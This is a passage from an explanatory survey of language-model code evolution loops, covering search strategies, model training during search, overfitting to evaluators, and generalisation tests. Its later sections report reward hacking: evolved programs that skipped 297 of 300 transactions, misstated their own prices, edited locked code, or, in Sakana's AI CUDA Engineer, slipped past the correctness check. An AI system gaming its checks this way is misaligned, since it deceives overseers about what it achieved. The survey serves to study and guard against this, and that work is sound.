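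For the tuning software, the researchers extracted 14 settings from the code, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, and chose a range for each. Every method had three runs, each with 24 hours of training time.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting program) | Nothing | about 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
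| Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical tuning method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur, a hybrid using Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even frontier models did not beat the best classical method. But Opus 4.6 and TPE differ by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, so it is better to treat them as equal. Still, Opus 4.6 was allowed to redesign the whole model and did no better than software that adjusted 14 numbers. The starting code was already an expert's work, and five minutes of training may be too short to reveal the benefits of a new design. The study also covers only one task.

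The language models were poor at keeping track of numbers. Qwen3.5-27B did worse than random search when it could change only the 14 settings, because it stayed close to a few familiar values. Two other methods showed the same model every earlier failure, but 48 and 61 percent of its trials still ran out of memory, compared with 56 percent for random search.

Centaur gives the language model a smaller role. A classical method called CMA-ES proposes all the settings, and in 30 percent of trials the model receives the proposal and can replace it. In one trial it changed a batch size of 61 to 64, because GPUs handle powers of two more efficiently. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80 percent of the trials, the average score worsened to 0.9902. At least on this task, the model was most useful for occasional advice based on knowledge of the field.

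### Changing what the model sees

*PACEvolve* describes several ways a long search can fail. The record of past experiments can bias new proposals, the search can get stuck around one good solution, and parallel searches can fail to benefit from one another's progress.

*VendiEvolve* measures how varied the whole population of programs is, to keep the search from getting stuck. Its name refers to the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. Ten copies of one program would score 1, and five copies each of two completely different programs would score 2. Unlike MAP-Elites, this kind of measure doesn't need a designer to choose categories beforehand. The system uses the measure to detect when the population is becoming too uniform, and keeps programs with different meanings in the prompts for later edits.

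VendiEvolve improved the final score on circle packing. In a second experiment on designing 3D objects, it preserved useful intermediate designs. These results suggest that variety helps a search, but a loop can maintain variety among its existing ideas without producing new ones.

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets the loop rewrite its own search strategy. The strategy determines which program becomes the parent, which others appear as examples, and whether the prompt asks for a small refinement, a structural change or any kind of edit. In a run of 100 iterations, EvoX checks its progress every ten. If the best score has risen by less than a set amount, GPT-5 writes a new strategy based on a summary of the population and a record of how earlier strategies performed. Changing the strategy leaves the archive of programs unchanged.

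EvoX grades each strategy by

J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W,

where s_start and s_end are the best scores before and after a window of W iterations. The logarithm gives more credit for progress from a high starting point. For example, a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 counts about 1.8 times as much as one from 0.30 to 0.35.

One test was to write a program that removes noise from a changing signal without smoothing away real changes or reacting too slowly. EvoX changed its strategy four times:

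| From iteration | Strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pick parents and examples at random | Simple moving averages |
| 20 | Refine the best program | No breakthrough |
| 40 | Combine programs with different strengths | Score up 0.119, from a hybrid of two smoothing methods |
| 60 | Make structural changes, including to neglected programs | Score up 0.056, from more advanced filters |
| 90 | Make small refinements | Score up 0.022 |

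A loop that always used the random strategy rose from 0.499 to only 0.530, and EvoX finished 34.1 percent higher. The EvoX run did more than tune constants, since it twice moved to a new family of filters. The filters were already established methods, though, and some came from a standard Python library.

Liu and colleagues report similar gains on most of almost 200 tasks. On 172 programming problems, EvoX's median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for OpenEvolve. The systems ran for equal numbers of iterations. In the later comparison by tokens, which used GPT-5 mini, EvoX was only slightly better than independent sampling on most tasks. EvoX was also one of the four frameworks in EvoTrace, all of which kept restoring deleted lines.

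### Training the model during the search

In most loops the language model's weights stay fixed, so earlier rounds affect its output only through the prompt. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover also use reinforcement learning to train the model on its own attempts, so it becomes more likely to propose the kinds of edits that scored well.

At each step, ThetaEvolve picks 32 parent programs and has the model write 16 edits of each, for a total of 512 proposals. It then trains the model to favour the highest-scoring edits of each parent. It penalises proposals that repeat a program from the archive, because the model could otherwise score well by copying an earlier success.

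Wang and colleagues compared trained and untrained models in the same loop. On the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 1.5498 after 65 steps without training and 1.5210 with it. Another 35 steps, or 17,920 proposals, improved the untrained average only to 1.5491. On this problem, the untrained loop had nearly stopped improving, and training helped more than additional proposals did.

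Training usually helped a smaller model too. On the 26 circles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.35 with training and 2.10 without it, although the untrained version made three times as many proposals. The only exception was a problem about matrices with large determinants, where the untrained model averaged 0.492 after 300 steps, slightly better than the trained model's 0.481 after 100.

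The trained model seems to have learned something general about improving programs. After 150 training steps on the circle problem, it also made faster progress on problems it had not trained on. Training that rewarded only correctly formatted answers brought no improvement, so the model had learned more than how to write a valid patch.

The archive still mattered when the model was trained. When every training attempt started from the original program, the results were worse than those of an untrained model with an archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise made almost no progress without its archive. Larger archives were also better for long runs. Runs with an archive of 70 programs improved faster at first but little after about 20,000 proposals, while runs with an archive of up to 10,000 programs kept improving.

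TTT-Discover, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trains the model to produce one exceptional program instead of a good average. For a given starting program, it maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the score of an attempt and β controls how much the highest scores dominate. Suppose four attempts score 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. With β = 20, the best one gets a weight of about 2.8 and each of the others about 0.4, so training concentrates on whatever produced the best program.

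The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps of 512 proposals each, at about $500 per run, and compared the results with their 25,600 independent samples. Lower values are better in every row of the table. The first GPU program performs a calculation from the protein-structure system AlphaFold, and the second is part of DeepSeek's language models.

| Problem | Best human result | Independent sampling | TTT-Discover |
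|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| AlphaFold calculation, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| DeepSeek calculation, microseconds | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

TTT-Discover trains the model and reuses earlier programs, while independent sampling does neither, so this comparison cannot show how much the training contributed. ThetaEvolve's comparison is better evidence about the effect of training.

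On the first autocorrelation inequality, the programs changed their approach during the run. Early ones used gradient methods and got the bound down to about 1.510. Later ones used linear programming, building on ideas from the mathematicians who held the previous record, and reached about 1.504. The last gains came from concentrating on the few constraints close to their limits. On the AlphaFold calculation, the organisers of the original competition judged that the program used much the same strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better. Both runs made progress by developing ideas that people already had.

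Training a large model for every problem uses a lot of computing power. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) therefore trains only a small model, which suggests high-level changes, and uses a larger one to write the code.

### Agents that choose their own directions

Station, a research environment for AI agents, can work without a score, and *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) applies it to questions with no simple measure of progress. Six agents, built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, choose their own directions, run experiments and write papers for one another. This is no longer strictly a code improvement loop, because no evaluator ranks the programs.

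Agents without a score may drift towards easy questions and overrate their importance. Station therefore makes each agent commit to a research plan for a fixed period, and a supervising agent allows changes only in exceptional cases. Every 50 rounds, the agents must stop and assess their work, often from the point of view of a human researcher.

Du and Chung took three recent papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the agents each paper's main question and experimental setup but withheld its findings. A language model counted how many of the findings appeared in the agents' reports, and a blinded expert assessment largely matched its judgements. Codex and AI Scientist-v2 are other research-agent systems. The ranges cover different models.

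| Research question | Station | Codex | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1 to 19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs follow a simple mathematical structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4 to 37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0 to 11.1% |
| **Average** | **62.7%** | **15.4%** | **14.4 to 20.6%** |

Some of these papers, particularly the one from 2025, might have been in the models' training data. But AI Scientist-v2 used the same three models and recovered far less, so exposure to the papers alone is unlikely to explain Station's lead. Removing both the supervisor and the periodic assessments lowered the result on the first question from 75.8 to 57.9 percent, which suggests the two helped the agents persist.

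Many of the findings the agents missed required building on an earlier result. For example, the agents found signs of planning inside the game-playing agent but did not discover that it plans in both directions. On a separate question, about how language models pass on traits through unrelated data, they proposed a new explanation for why the transfer sometimes fails and a way to restore it.

Station also worked on 14 mathematics problems, 12 of them from AlphaEvolve's collection, and obtained new results on five, according to *Descubrimiento matemático autónomo con agentes IA* (Blanco, 2026). One result was a set of new arrangements of 604 spheres in 11 dimensions, the same number of spheres that EinsteinArena had reached in April. Others were an infinite family of Kakeya sets and a better lower bound for the Erdős overlap problem. These two required general arguments as well as a good example,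 which is more than a loop usually produces by scoring one object at a time.

### Who sets the goal, the evaluator and the representation?

Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended process as one that keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. Researchers could test this directly by giving a language model the first part of a run and measuring how well it predicts later programs. EvoTrace offers only indirect evidence against open-endedness. If a growing share of new lines repeats old ones, later programs probably become easier to predict, and so less novel.

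Another test is to ask who controls the goal, the evaluator and the representation, meaning the form in which the system expresses possible answers.

| System | Goal | Evaluator | Representation | What the system changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VendiEvolve | People | People | Mostly people | Which programs the model sees |
| EvoX | People | People | Mostly people | Its search strategy |
| ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover | People | People | Mostly people | The model's weights |
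| Yu and colleagues' system | People | People | Partly the agents | Its agents' instructions |
| Station, without a score | People set the question, agents the direction | Agents during the run, people or a model afterwards | Mostly the agents | Its research directions |

A fixed evaluator can put an upper limit on progress even when almost everything else can change. Yu and colleagues call their system open-ended because its hyper agent can rewrite its own instructions. On ordinary minimisation problems, however, they score the optimiser it designs by

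(f₀ − f_T) / (f₀ − f*),

where f₀ is the value at the start, f_T is the best value the optimiser finds and f* is the known best. The score reaches 1 when the optimiser finds the known best value. After that, further changes to the agents or the optimiser cannot raise it.

A fixed representation limits a search in a similar way, as it did on the uncertainty inequality until people changed the formula.

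Station comes closest to open-endedness, because its agents decide what to investigate and when a finding is worth pursuing. But people choose the question, and the agents work on it for only 300 rounds. Without a score, they also have no reliable way to recognise an important result. Du and Chung report that the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers found uninteresting or unpromising.

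## Do the gains hold on tests the loop never saw?

A mathematical construction such as the arrangement of 593 spheres needs no further tests, because a computer can check the object itself. A scheduler, a classifier or a coding agent will have to handle new tasks, and its score on the evaluator's limited sample only estimates how well it will do on them. A loop makes hundreds of these estimates and keeps the program with the highest one, so that program's score is likely to overstate how well it will do.

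### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose a loop writes 50 scaffolds for answering mathematics questions, and each of them would get 40 percent right in the long run. The evaluator tries each scaffold on 90 questions. The standard error of a score is then √(0.4 × 0.6 / 90), or about 5 percentage points, so the scores spread out around 40 percent even though the scaffolds are equally good. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of n scores is on average

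μ + mₙσ,

where μ is the true accuracy, σ is the standard error and mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 scaffolds, mₙ is about 2.25, so the expected top score is 40 + 2.25 × 5, or about 51 percent. The loop appears to have gained 11 points, and on average all 11 would disappear on a new set of questions.

A longer search makes the problem worse. With 1,000 equally good scaffolds, the expected top score is about 56 percent. Testing on four times as many questions would halve the standard error and lower the expected top score of 50 scaffolds to about 46 percent.

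Real scaffolds differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If their true accuracies also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, the best estimate of a scaffold's true accuracy after it scores s is

μ + (s − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When τ and σ are both 5 points, the top score among 50 scaffolds averages about 56 percent, and the true accuracy of the top-scoring scaffold averages about 48 percent. The search has found a better scaffold, but half of the apparent gain is luck. An inflated score can also misdirect the rest of the run, because the program that received it becomes a parent and may stay ranked above better programs.

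A program can overfit through luck or by suiting the particular tasks in the evaluator. In the second case, it will keep scoring well on those tasks but do worse on others. Running the winner again on the same tasks exposes luck, but detecting a poor fit to other tasks requires new ones. A lower score on new tasks may just mean that they are harder, so a fair test also needs a comparison program that no search selected.

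### Scaffolds for competition mathematics

Gideoni and colleagues ran an experiment much like the example. The scaffolds answered questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and could call GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question. The evaluator used each of the 30 questions from 2024 three times, for a total of 90 runs. The 2025 contest was the held-out test.

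The researchers compared three ways of searching for a scaffold: ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS, and independent sampling, which tested 50 scaffolds. They also wrote a majority-vote scaffold by hand, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

All the searched scaffolds lost more than 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 contests, while majority voting lost about 5 and outscored them all on the 2025 questions. Nobody had picked majority voting for its 2024 score, so its loss roughly shows how much harder the new questions were for the model. GPT-4.1 nano may also have seen the 2024 questions, since its training data ran to June 2024. Neither the harder questions nor this possible exposure explains why the searched scaffolds lost more than majority voting.

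Luck probably accounts for much of it. When the researchers ran the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, their scores fell on the 2024 questions too. ShinkaEvolve's apparent difference from independent sampling also disappeared. The chance that one run of its scaffold would beat one run of the scaffold from independent sampling was 0.49.

The additional loss is also about as large as selection on noisy scores would produce. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the score's standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 runs of each question, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 points with three runs. This is lower than the 5 points in the example because every run uses the same 30 questions, and the model gets many of them consistently right or wrong. With this much noise, picking the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would inflate the top score by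 about 5 points.

### Testing the leaders again

Testing every scaffold more thoroughly would be expensive, since one evaluation typically costs $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, a form of staged testing that some loops already use. For example, testing 50 scaffolds on 90 questions each and then the best ten on 300 more would take 7,500 question runs, half as many as testing all 50 on 300 questions.

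They also suggest ranking the leaders by how often a run of one beats a run of each of the others, instead of by average score. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20 percent, while another scores 12 percent in nine runs out of ten and 100 percent in the other. The second has the higher average, 20.8 percent, but usually loses. Someone who runs a scaffold thousands of times should care about the average, while someone who runs it once may prefer the reliable one.

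With the cascade and this ranking, independent sampling chose a scaffold that outperformed all those found without them. More careful testing therefore fixed the selection, but the chosen scaffold still did only about as well as a simple handwritten one that takes a majority vote over ten answers.

Choosing the top scorer on the second test slightly inflates that score too. With 300 independent questions, the standard error is still nearly 3 points, and the best of ten equally good candidates would score about 4 points too high on average. An unbiased final score requires a third set of runs that played no part in choosing the winner.

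### Programming contests with private tests

ALE-Bench contests have public test cases, which a loop can use during its search, and private ones, which decide a program's final standing. Pelleriti and colleagues took 30 combinations of framework and contest from their recorded runs. For each, they compared how the starting program and the program with the best public score performed on the private cases.

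| Framework | Contests scored | Better on private tests | Unchanged | Worse on private tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30 percent of their contests, though by these counts three did. Altogether, nine of the 30 programs improved on the private tests, nine got worse and 12 did not change. A higher public score was therefore poor evidence that a program had really improved.

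Six of the nine losses were under 200 points on AtCoder's rating scale, and some were only a few points. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points, and there were gains of similar size. On one contest, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. On another, three frameworks lost points and only ShinkaEvolve gained. Swings of well over a thousand points may mean that the new program failed outright on some private cases, or that the starting program had failed and the new one worked.

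These results don't show that one framework generalises better than another. Each has fewer than ten contests, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that the contest predicted overfitting better than the framework did.

### Classifiers that guard Gemini

Google DeepMind has tested the results of a long AlphaEvolve search on deliberately different data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and take far less compute to run than a second language model. AlphaEvolve began with a standard design called an attention probe and tried about 2,500 variations.

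The best design reduced the weighted error on the test sets from 3.53 to 2.53 percent. In this measure, a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the test sets included kinds of prompt missing from training. The gain is therefore real, but smaller than expected from the progress during the search.

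Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the difference to "climbing randomness". A probe's quality depends on the random numbers used to start its training, and a large early improvement in the search probably came from lucky starts. They reduced the noise by having the evaluator train each design several times. To decide how much computing to use for this, they simulated a simplified search in which every program was a random draw, measured with some error.

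Performance on individual test sets was uneven:

| Type of error | Starting probe | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| False alarms on harmless long prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Missed attacks using newly written jailbreaks | 43.4% | 27.6% |

The search score left out harmless long prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The evolved probe did worse than the starting one on the long prompts and known jailbreaks, but better on newly written jailbreaks. Results on measures left out of the score don't always get worse, but the loop can keep changes that worsen them.

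The researchers had also designed a probe by hand, with a test error of 2.64 percent. It beat AlphaEvolve's probe in 51 percent of repeated comparisons that allowed for lucky training runs, so the two performed about equally well. The researchers then chose their own design for further experiments.

Kramár and colleagues advise other users to start with a short search, check the results on measures outside the score, find out why those measures lag behind the score, and then search for longer. This is sensible, but researchers who keep changing the evaluator in response to a held-out test gradually make that test part of the selection process.

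### Predicting links in unfamiliar networks

The clearest success on new data is in link prediction, where an algorithm uses part of a network, such as a friendship network, food web or power grid, to predict which other pairs of nodes are linked. Vlaskin and Altmann (2026), in *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks*, built a small loop modelled on AlphaEvolve and scored its programs on ten networks, six of them synthetic. They then tested the best programs on 580 real networks that the loop had never used.

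The score, AUC, is the probability that an algorithm ranks a randomly chosen hidden link above a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing scores 0.5. The best of the four human-designed methods combines 42 measures of network structure.

| Method | Ten networks used in the search | 550 unseen networks | 30 further unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-designed method | Not given | 0.778 | 0.869 |
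| Program evolved with Gemini | 0.896 | 0.913 | 0.951 |
| Program evolved with Qwen | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.940 |

The evolved programs kept their scores on unseen networks. Gemini's scored higher there, possibly because Vlaskin and Altmann had chosen the four real networks in the evaluator partly for their difficulty for existing methods. Three more searches, with different training networks or a longer run, also produced programs that beat the best human-designed method. The programs are ordinary machine-learning classifiers that use a well-chosen set of mostly familiar measurements, so a large gain that carries over to unseen networks did not require a new kind of algorithm.

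The program evolved with Qwen nevertheless had a weakness that tests on the unseen networks did not reveal. It used the difference between two nodes' identification numbers in the data file as a clue. These numbers are supposed to be arbitrary, but in the synthetic networks and many of the real ones they carry information about which nodes are linked, perhaps because whoever recorded the data listed related nodes together.

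Vlaskin and Altmann exposed the problem by shuffling the numbers, which leaves the network unchanged. The Qwen program's score dropped noticeably. The Gemini program doesn't use the numbers, so its score didn't change. New data is a weak test if it shares an accidental pattern with the data used in the search. Deliberately removing the pattern is a better test, but someone has to suspect the pattern first.

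### Outside the conditions of the search

Poudel and colleagues evolved a rule for discarding parts of a language model's working memory. The rule scores each piece of text by a weighted sum of three measures of the attention the piece receives, with fixed weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. They tested it on RULER, a benchmark whose tasks mostly involve finding information in long texts, using two language models, two text lengths and five levels of compression.

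The rule was compared with five existing methods and beat them in all 12 settings where it had to discard at least three quarters of the memory. When it had to discard 88 percent, its lead over the next best method ranged from 5.6 to 15.4 points. When it had to discard half or less, the methods scored about the same. The loop had selected programs by testing them on small parts of RULER, so these results show transfer across models and lengths more clearly than transfer to new kinds of task.

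On LongBench-v2, which tests understanding of long documents, the rule scored 0.187 and an existing method scored 0.264. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.25. Neither method did much better than that, so the comparison is weak evidence about which is better. Still, the rule's success on RULER did not carry over to LongBench-v2.

An earlier version had failed after a much smaller change in conditions. The loop evolved it while discarding only 12 percent of the memory, and it fell about 20 points behind existing methods when it had to discard 25 percent and about 40 points behind at 83 percent. Poudel and colleagues then moved the search to 83 percent, replaced all five of the old measures and wrote a new starting program. That program already scored about 91.2 on RULER, and evolution added only about 0.2 by adjusting its weights. Most of the lasting improvement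 therefore came from people who noticed the failure and redesigned the problem.

An improvement can also hold up on new data and still have little practical use. The master's thesis *Capability-Bounded Code Evolution with Large Language Models* (Cozzuto, 2026) evolved programs that plan delivery routes for vehicles with limited capacity. On held-out problems, the programs always produced valid routes and beat some weak baselines. They did not beat Clarke–Wright savings, a classical method that merges short routes whenever this saves distance, and a modern routing program beat both.

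### Agents on new tasks and with new models

Evolved agents are harder to test because each attempt takes longer and the results vary more. According to *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), studies of agent evolution often contradict one another: the same method helps on one benchmark and fails on another, and the ranking of methods changes from paper to paper. If evaluations are unreliable, a method can look best because of luck.

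Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic recent comparison in *Beneath the Surface*. They applied four evolution methods to two coding scaffolds on each of two benchmarks, producing 16 evolved agents, all using GPT-5.4. One benchmark had 97 customer-service tasks for a bank, and the other had 89 command-line tasks. The researchers reserved some tasks in each benchmark for the final test.

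On the reserved tasks, ten of the 16 agents succeeded more often than their starting agents. If evolution had no effect and each agent were equally likely to improve or get worse, ten or more would still improve about 23 percent of the time. The result is more convincing for the two methods that mainly re-engineer the agent's implementation, which improved seven of their eight agents. The other two methods, which turn feedback into reusable instructions and similar changes, improved three of eight. They improved none of their four agents built on OpenAI's Codex, where evolution could change only the prompts, settings and other outer layers.

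On each full benchmark, all 16 agents solved some tasks that their starting agents never had, and failed others that their starting agents had solved. One banking agent's average success rate rose 5.2 points, but it failed ten tasks that its starting agent had solved. Some of these changes are probably chance, because each agent had only eight attempts at each task. An agent with a one-in-eight chance of success fails all eight attempts about a third of the time, even if it hasn't changed. A higher average can still include real losses, so it makes sense for users who depend on particular tasks to check them individually.

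Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the agents on entirely different benchmarks. The agents usually solved fewer general tasks than their starting agents did, but those built on Codex solved more coding tasks.

Other studies report more successful transfer. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested agents on benchmarks that played no part in their selection. Some of the largest gains came on WeatherBench 2, where the agents improved the core of a physics-based weather model. The selection tasks included no weather forecasting, so these agents had learned something more general than how to score well on their own evaluator.

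Running an evolved agent on a different language model tests whether its scaffold merely compensates for one model's weaknesses. The best agent in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) still outperformed its starting agent when both ran on several other GPT and Claude models. Most of the changes that had improved it were to workflow and tool use, which most models need. *Mendel Gödel Machine* changed the benchmark as well as the model. Its agents evolved on small programming exercises with a Qwen model, then were tested on real software issues, first with Qwen and later with DeepSeek models. They kept an advantage. Agents from the Huxley-Gödel Machine did too, but theirs was less consistent.

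These comparisons measure progress from a starting agent, and progress is easy when that agent is crude, as it was for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Transfer is more impressive if the evolved agent also beats a good human-designed scaffold on the new task.

### A test that would show persistence

A convincing experiment would keep the search, the choice of a winner and the final measurement separate:

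1. Before the search, divide the tasks into three sets: one for the loop's evaluator, one for re-testing the leaders and one for the final test. Keep near-copies of the same task in the same set.
2. Run the loop several times and choose one winner from each run, using only the first two sets. Then stop changing the winners.
3. Give the final test to every winner, the starting program, the best program from independent sampling at the same cost and a strong human-designed alternative. Report the average over all runs as well as the best one.
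4. Repeat the final test with another language model, with tasks of a different kind and with tasks that appeared after the search ended. Change one of these at a time, so that the cause of any loss is clear.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses part of this design. Its scaffolds evolve only on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software issues, and with only one of two language models. The researchers then switch to the other model without evolving the scaffolds further, and also test them on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot.

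The final test should report how much of the gain survived:

share retained = (winner − starting program, on the final test) / (winner − starting program, on the evaluator).

Measuring the gain over the starting program on each test corrects for the final test being harder or easier. For example, if a scaffold rises from 40 to 52 percent during the search, then scores 41 percent on a final test where the starting program scores 35, it has kept 6 of the 12 points it gained.

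Such a test needs many tasks. Suppose one agent solves about 40 percent of them and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the two agents work on separate samples, each needs about 1,500 tasks. Giving both agents the same tasks usually reduces this number, but the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified may still be too few. Running each task several times reduces the noise caused by an agent behaving differently from run to run, but it cannot make up for a narrow selection of tasks.

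For software in use, the final test also has to continue over time. Magellan took a first step by applying its compiler rule to four monthly versions of the same program. A stronger test would run the old and new rules side by side on randomly assigned machines for a year, while the workload changes in unplanned ways.

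## Programs that win by exploiting flaws in the evaluator

An exploit scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the task, whereas an overfitted program still does the task. New test cases can reveal overfitting, but not an exploit if the same flawed code scores them. Rerunning the test doesn't help much either, because an exploit's high score usually isn't due to luck.

Selection makes the problem worse because a program that exploits a flaw scores well and is likely to be chosen as a parent, and edited versions of it usually rely on the same flaw. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* warns that a single exploit can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search almost meaningless.

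The loop can also lose legitimate improvements. Poudel and colleagues evolved rules for discarding part of a language model's memory. In one run, the best program at iteration 1,073 used a promising new kind of rule, but the search later dropped it. The run's final winner, from iteration 1,264, was an exploit that had changed code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve doesn't reject patches to locked code, and its default prompt contains nothing about the comments that mark the editable part. The researchers threw out the winner and reported the earlier program instead.

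### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

The clearest case comes from the transaction-scheduling task in the two studies by Oved and colleagues. A program receives three workloads of 100 database transactions each and has to order them so that they finish quickly. Its score is

1,000,000 / (1 + makespan),

where the makespan is the simulated time needed to finish the schedules. The evaluator checked that a schedule repeated no transaction, but not that it included them all. A list containing only transaction 7 therefore counted as a valid schedule for 100 transactions.

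AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. Its makespan was 46, so it scored 1,000,000/47, or about 21,277, more than four times any earlier result.

| Loop | Best score in 40 runs | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

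EvoX, the only loop whose best program did the whole task, came last. OpenEvolve's exploit is the more worrying of the two because its program beat EvoX's by only 13 percent. A researcher would probably investigate a fourfold jump but could easily mistake a 13 percent gain for ordinary progress.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the extreme exploit, but they raised its average to 4,766, the highest of the three loops. If both exploits scored 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900, which is below the average of either other loop. Studies of these loops usually report one to three runs, and three runs drawn at random from these 40 would include at least one of the two exploits only about 15 percent of the time.

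In their October study, Oved and colleagues reran the winning programs and counted the transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all proposals had the exploit's score. Removing such programs reduced AdaEvolve's apparent advantage over independent sampling on this task from fivefold to 2 percent. The task comes from the Berkeley group's benchmark, but these results don't show that the group's own published schedules were incomplete.

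### Prices that the program supplies

Cloudcast, the task of sending data cheaply to several clouds, had a different flaw. Each program returned a plan that included a description of the network links it used, and the simulator calculated the bill from that description instead of from the official network. If a link cost 10 cents per gigabyte and the plan listed it at 1 cent, the simulator would charge a tenth of the true price, and the plan would still deliver all the data.

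Checking that all the data arrived could not catch this exploit, and running the program again produced the same false bill. Oved and colleagues found it only by comparing the submitted network with the original. They checked the best program from each run on all five of their tasks:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Best programs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules that leave out transactions | 3 of 120 |
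| Cloudcast | Plans that send no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstate their own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Servers that answer only 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing and Heilbronn triangles | No exploit found | 0 of 120 on each |

The researchers excluded PRISM's invalid programs from their results from the start, because the logs recorded how many requests each program answered. The two geometry evaluators check the finished answer directly, so they are much harder to exploit.

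A flaw can also go unnoticed with one model but matter with another. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 of the best scheduling programs they checked included every transaction, but three Cloudcast programs misstated their price.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known public case involved Sakana AI, which later built ShinkaEvolve. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., February 2025) describes a system that writes GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A language model first translates code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into a working kernel. An evolutionary loop then tries to make the kernel faster, using prompts that contain up to five earlier kernels ordered from slowest to fastest.

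The test was KernelBench, a set of 250 operations and small neural networks written in PyTorch. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. Lange and colleagues' project page also advertised speedups including 381 times for one normalisation step and 147 times for multiplying triangular matrices.

After Sakana published the kernels, the Twitter user @main_horse tested some of them and helped show that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code. Lange and colleagues describe a memory exploit that let the system avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases.

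This was probably a KernelBench bug that *Kevin* (2025) describes. The evaluator ran the PyTorch version immediately before the new kernel, and the kernel's output could be placed in the memory that still held the correct answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer would then pass. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists an extreme version in which the kernel does nothing.

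Sakana soon issued a correction. In a statement reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said evolution with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Ha said the system had "cheated" and the real gains were about 10 to 100 percent in preliminary results.

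The revised paper still reports a median speedup of 1.52 times, which is within Ha's range. A median hardly changes if only a few extreme results are false. The paper also reports speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations, such as multiplying by a diagonal matrix. The diagonal matrix speedup is plausible because the operation only has to scale each row, while a standard matrix multiplication also processes all the zeros.

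Sakana AI's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduces a benchmark with more varied tests and uses language models to screen out incorrect kernels.

### How common invalid speedups are

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) gives the most direct figures on agents that optimise kernels. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total. The most common exploits were:

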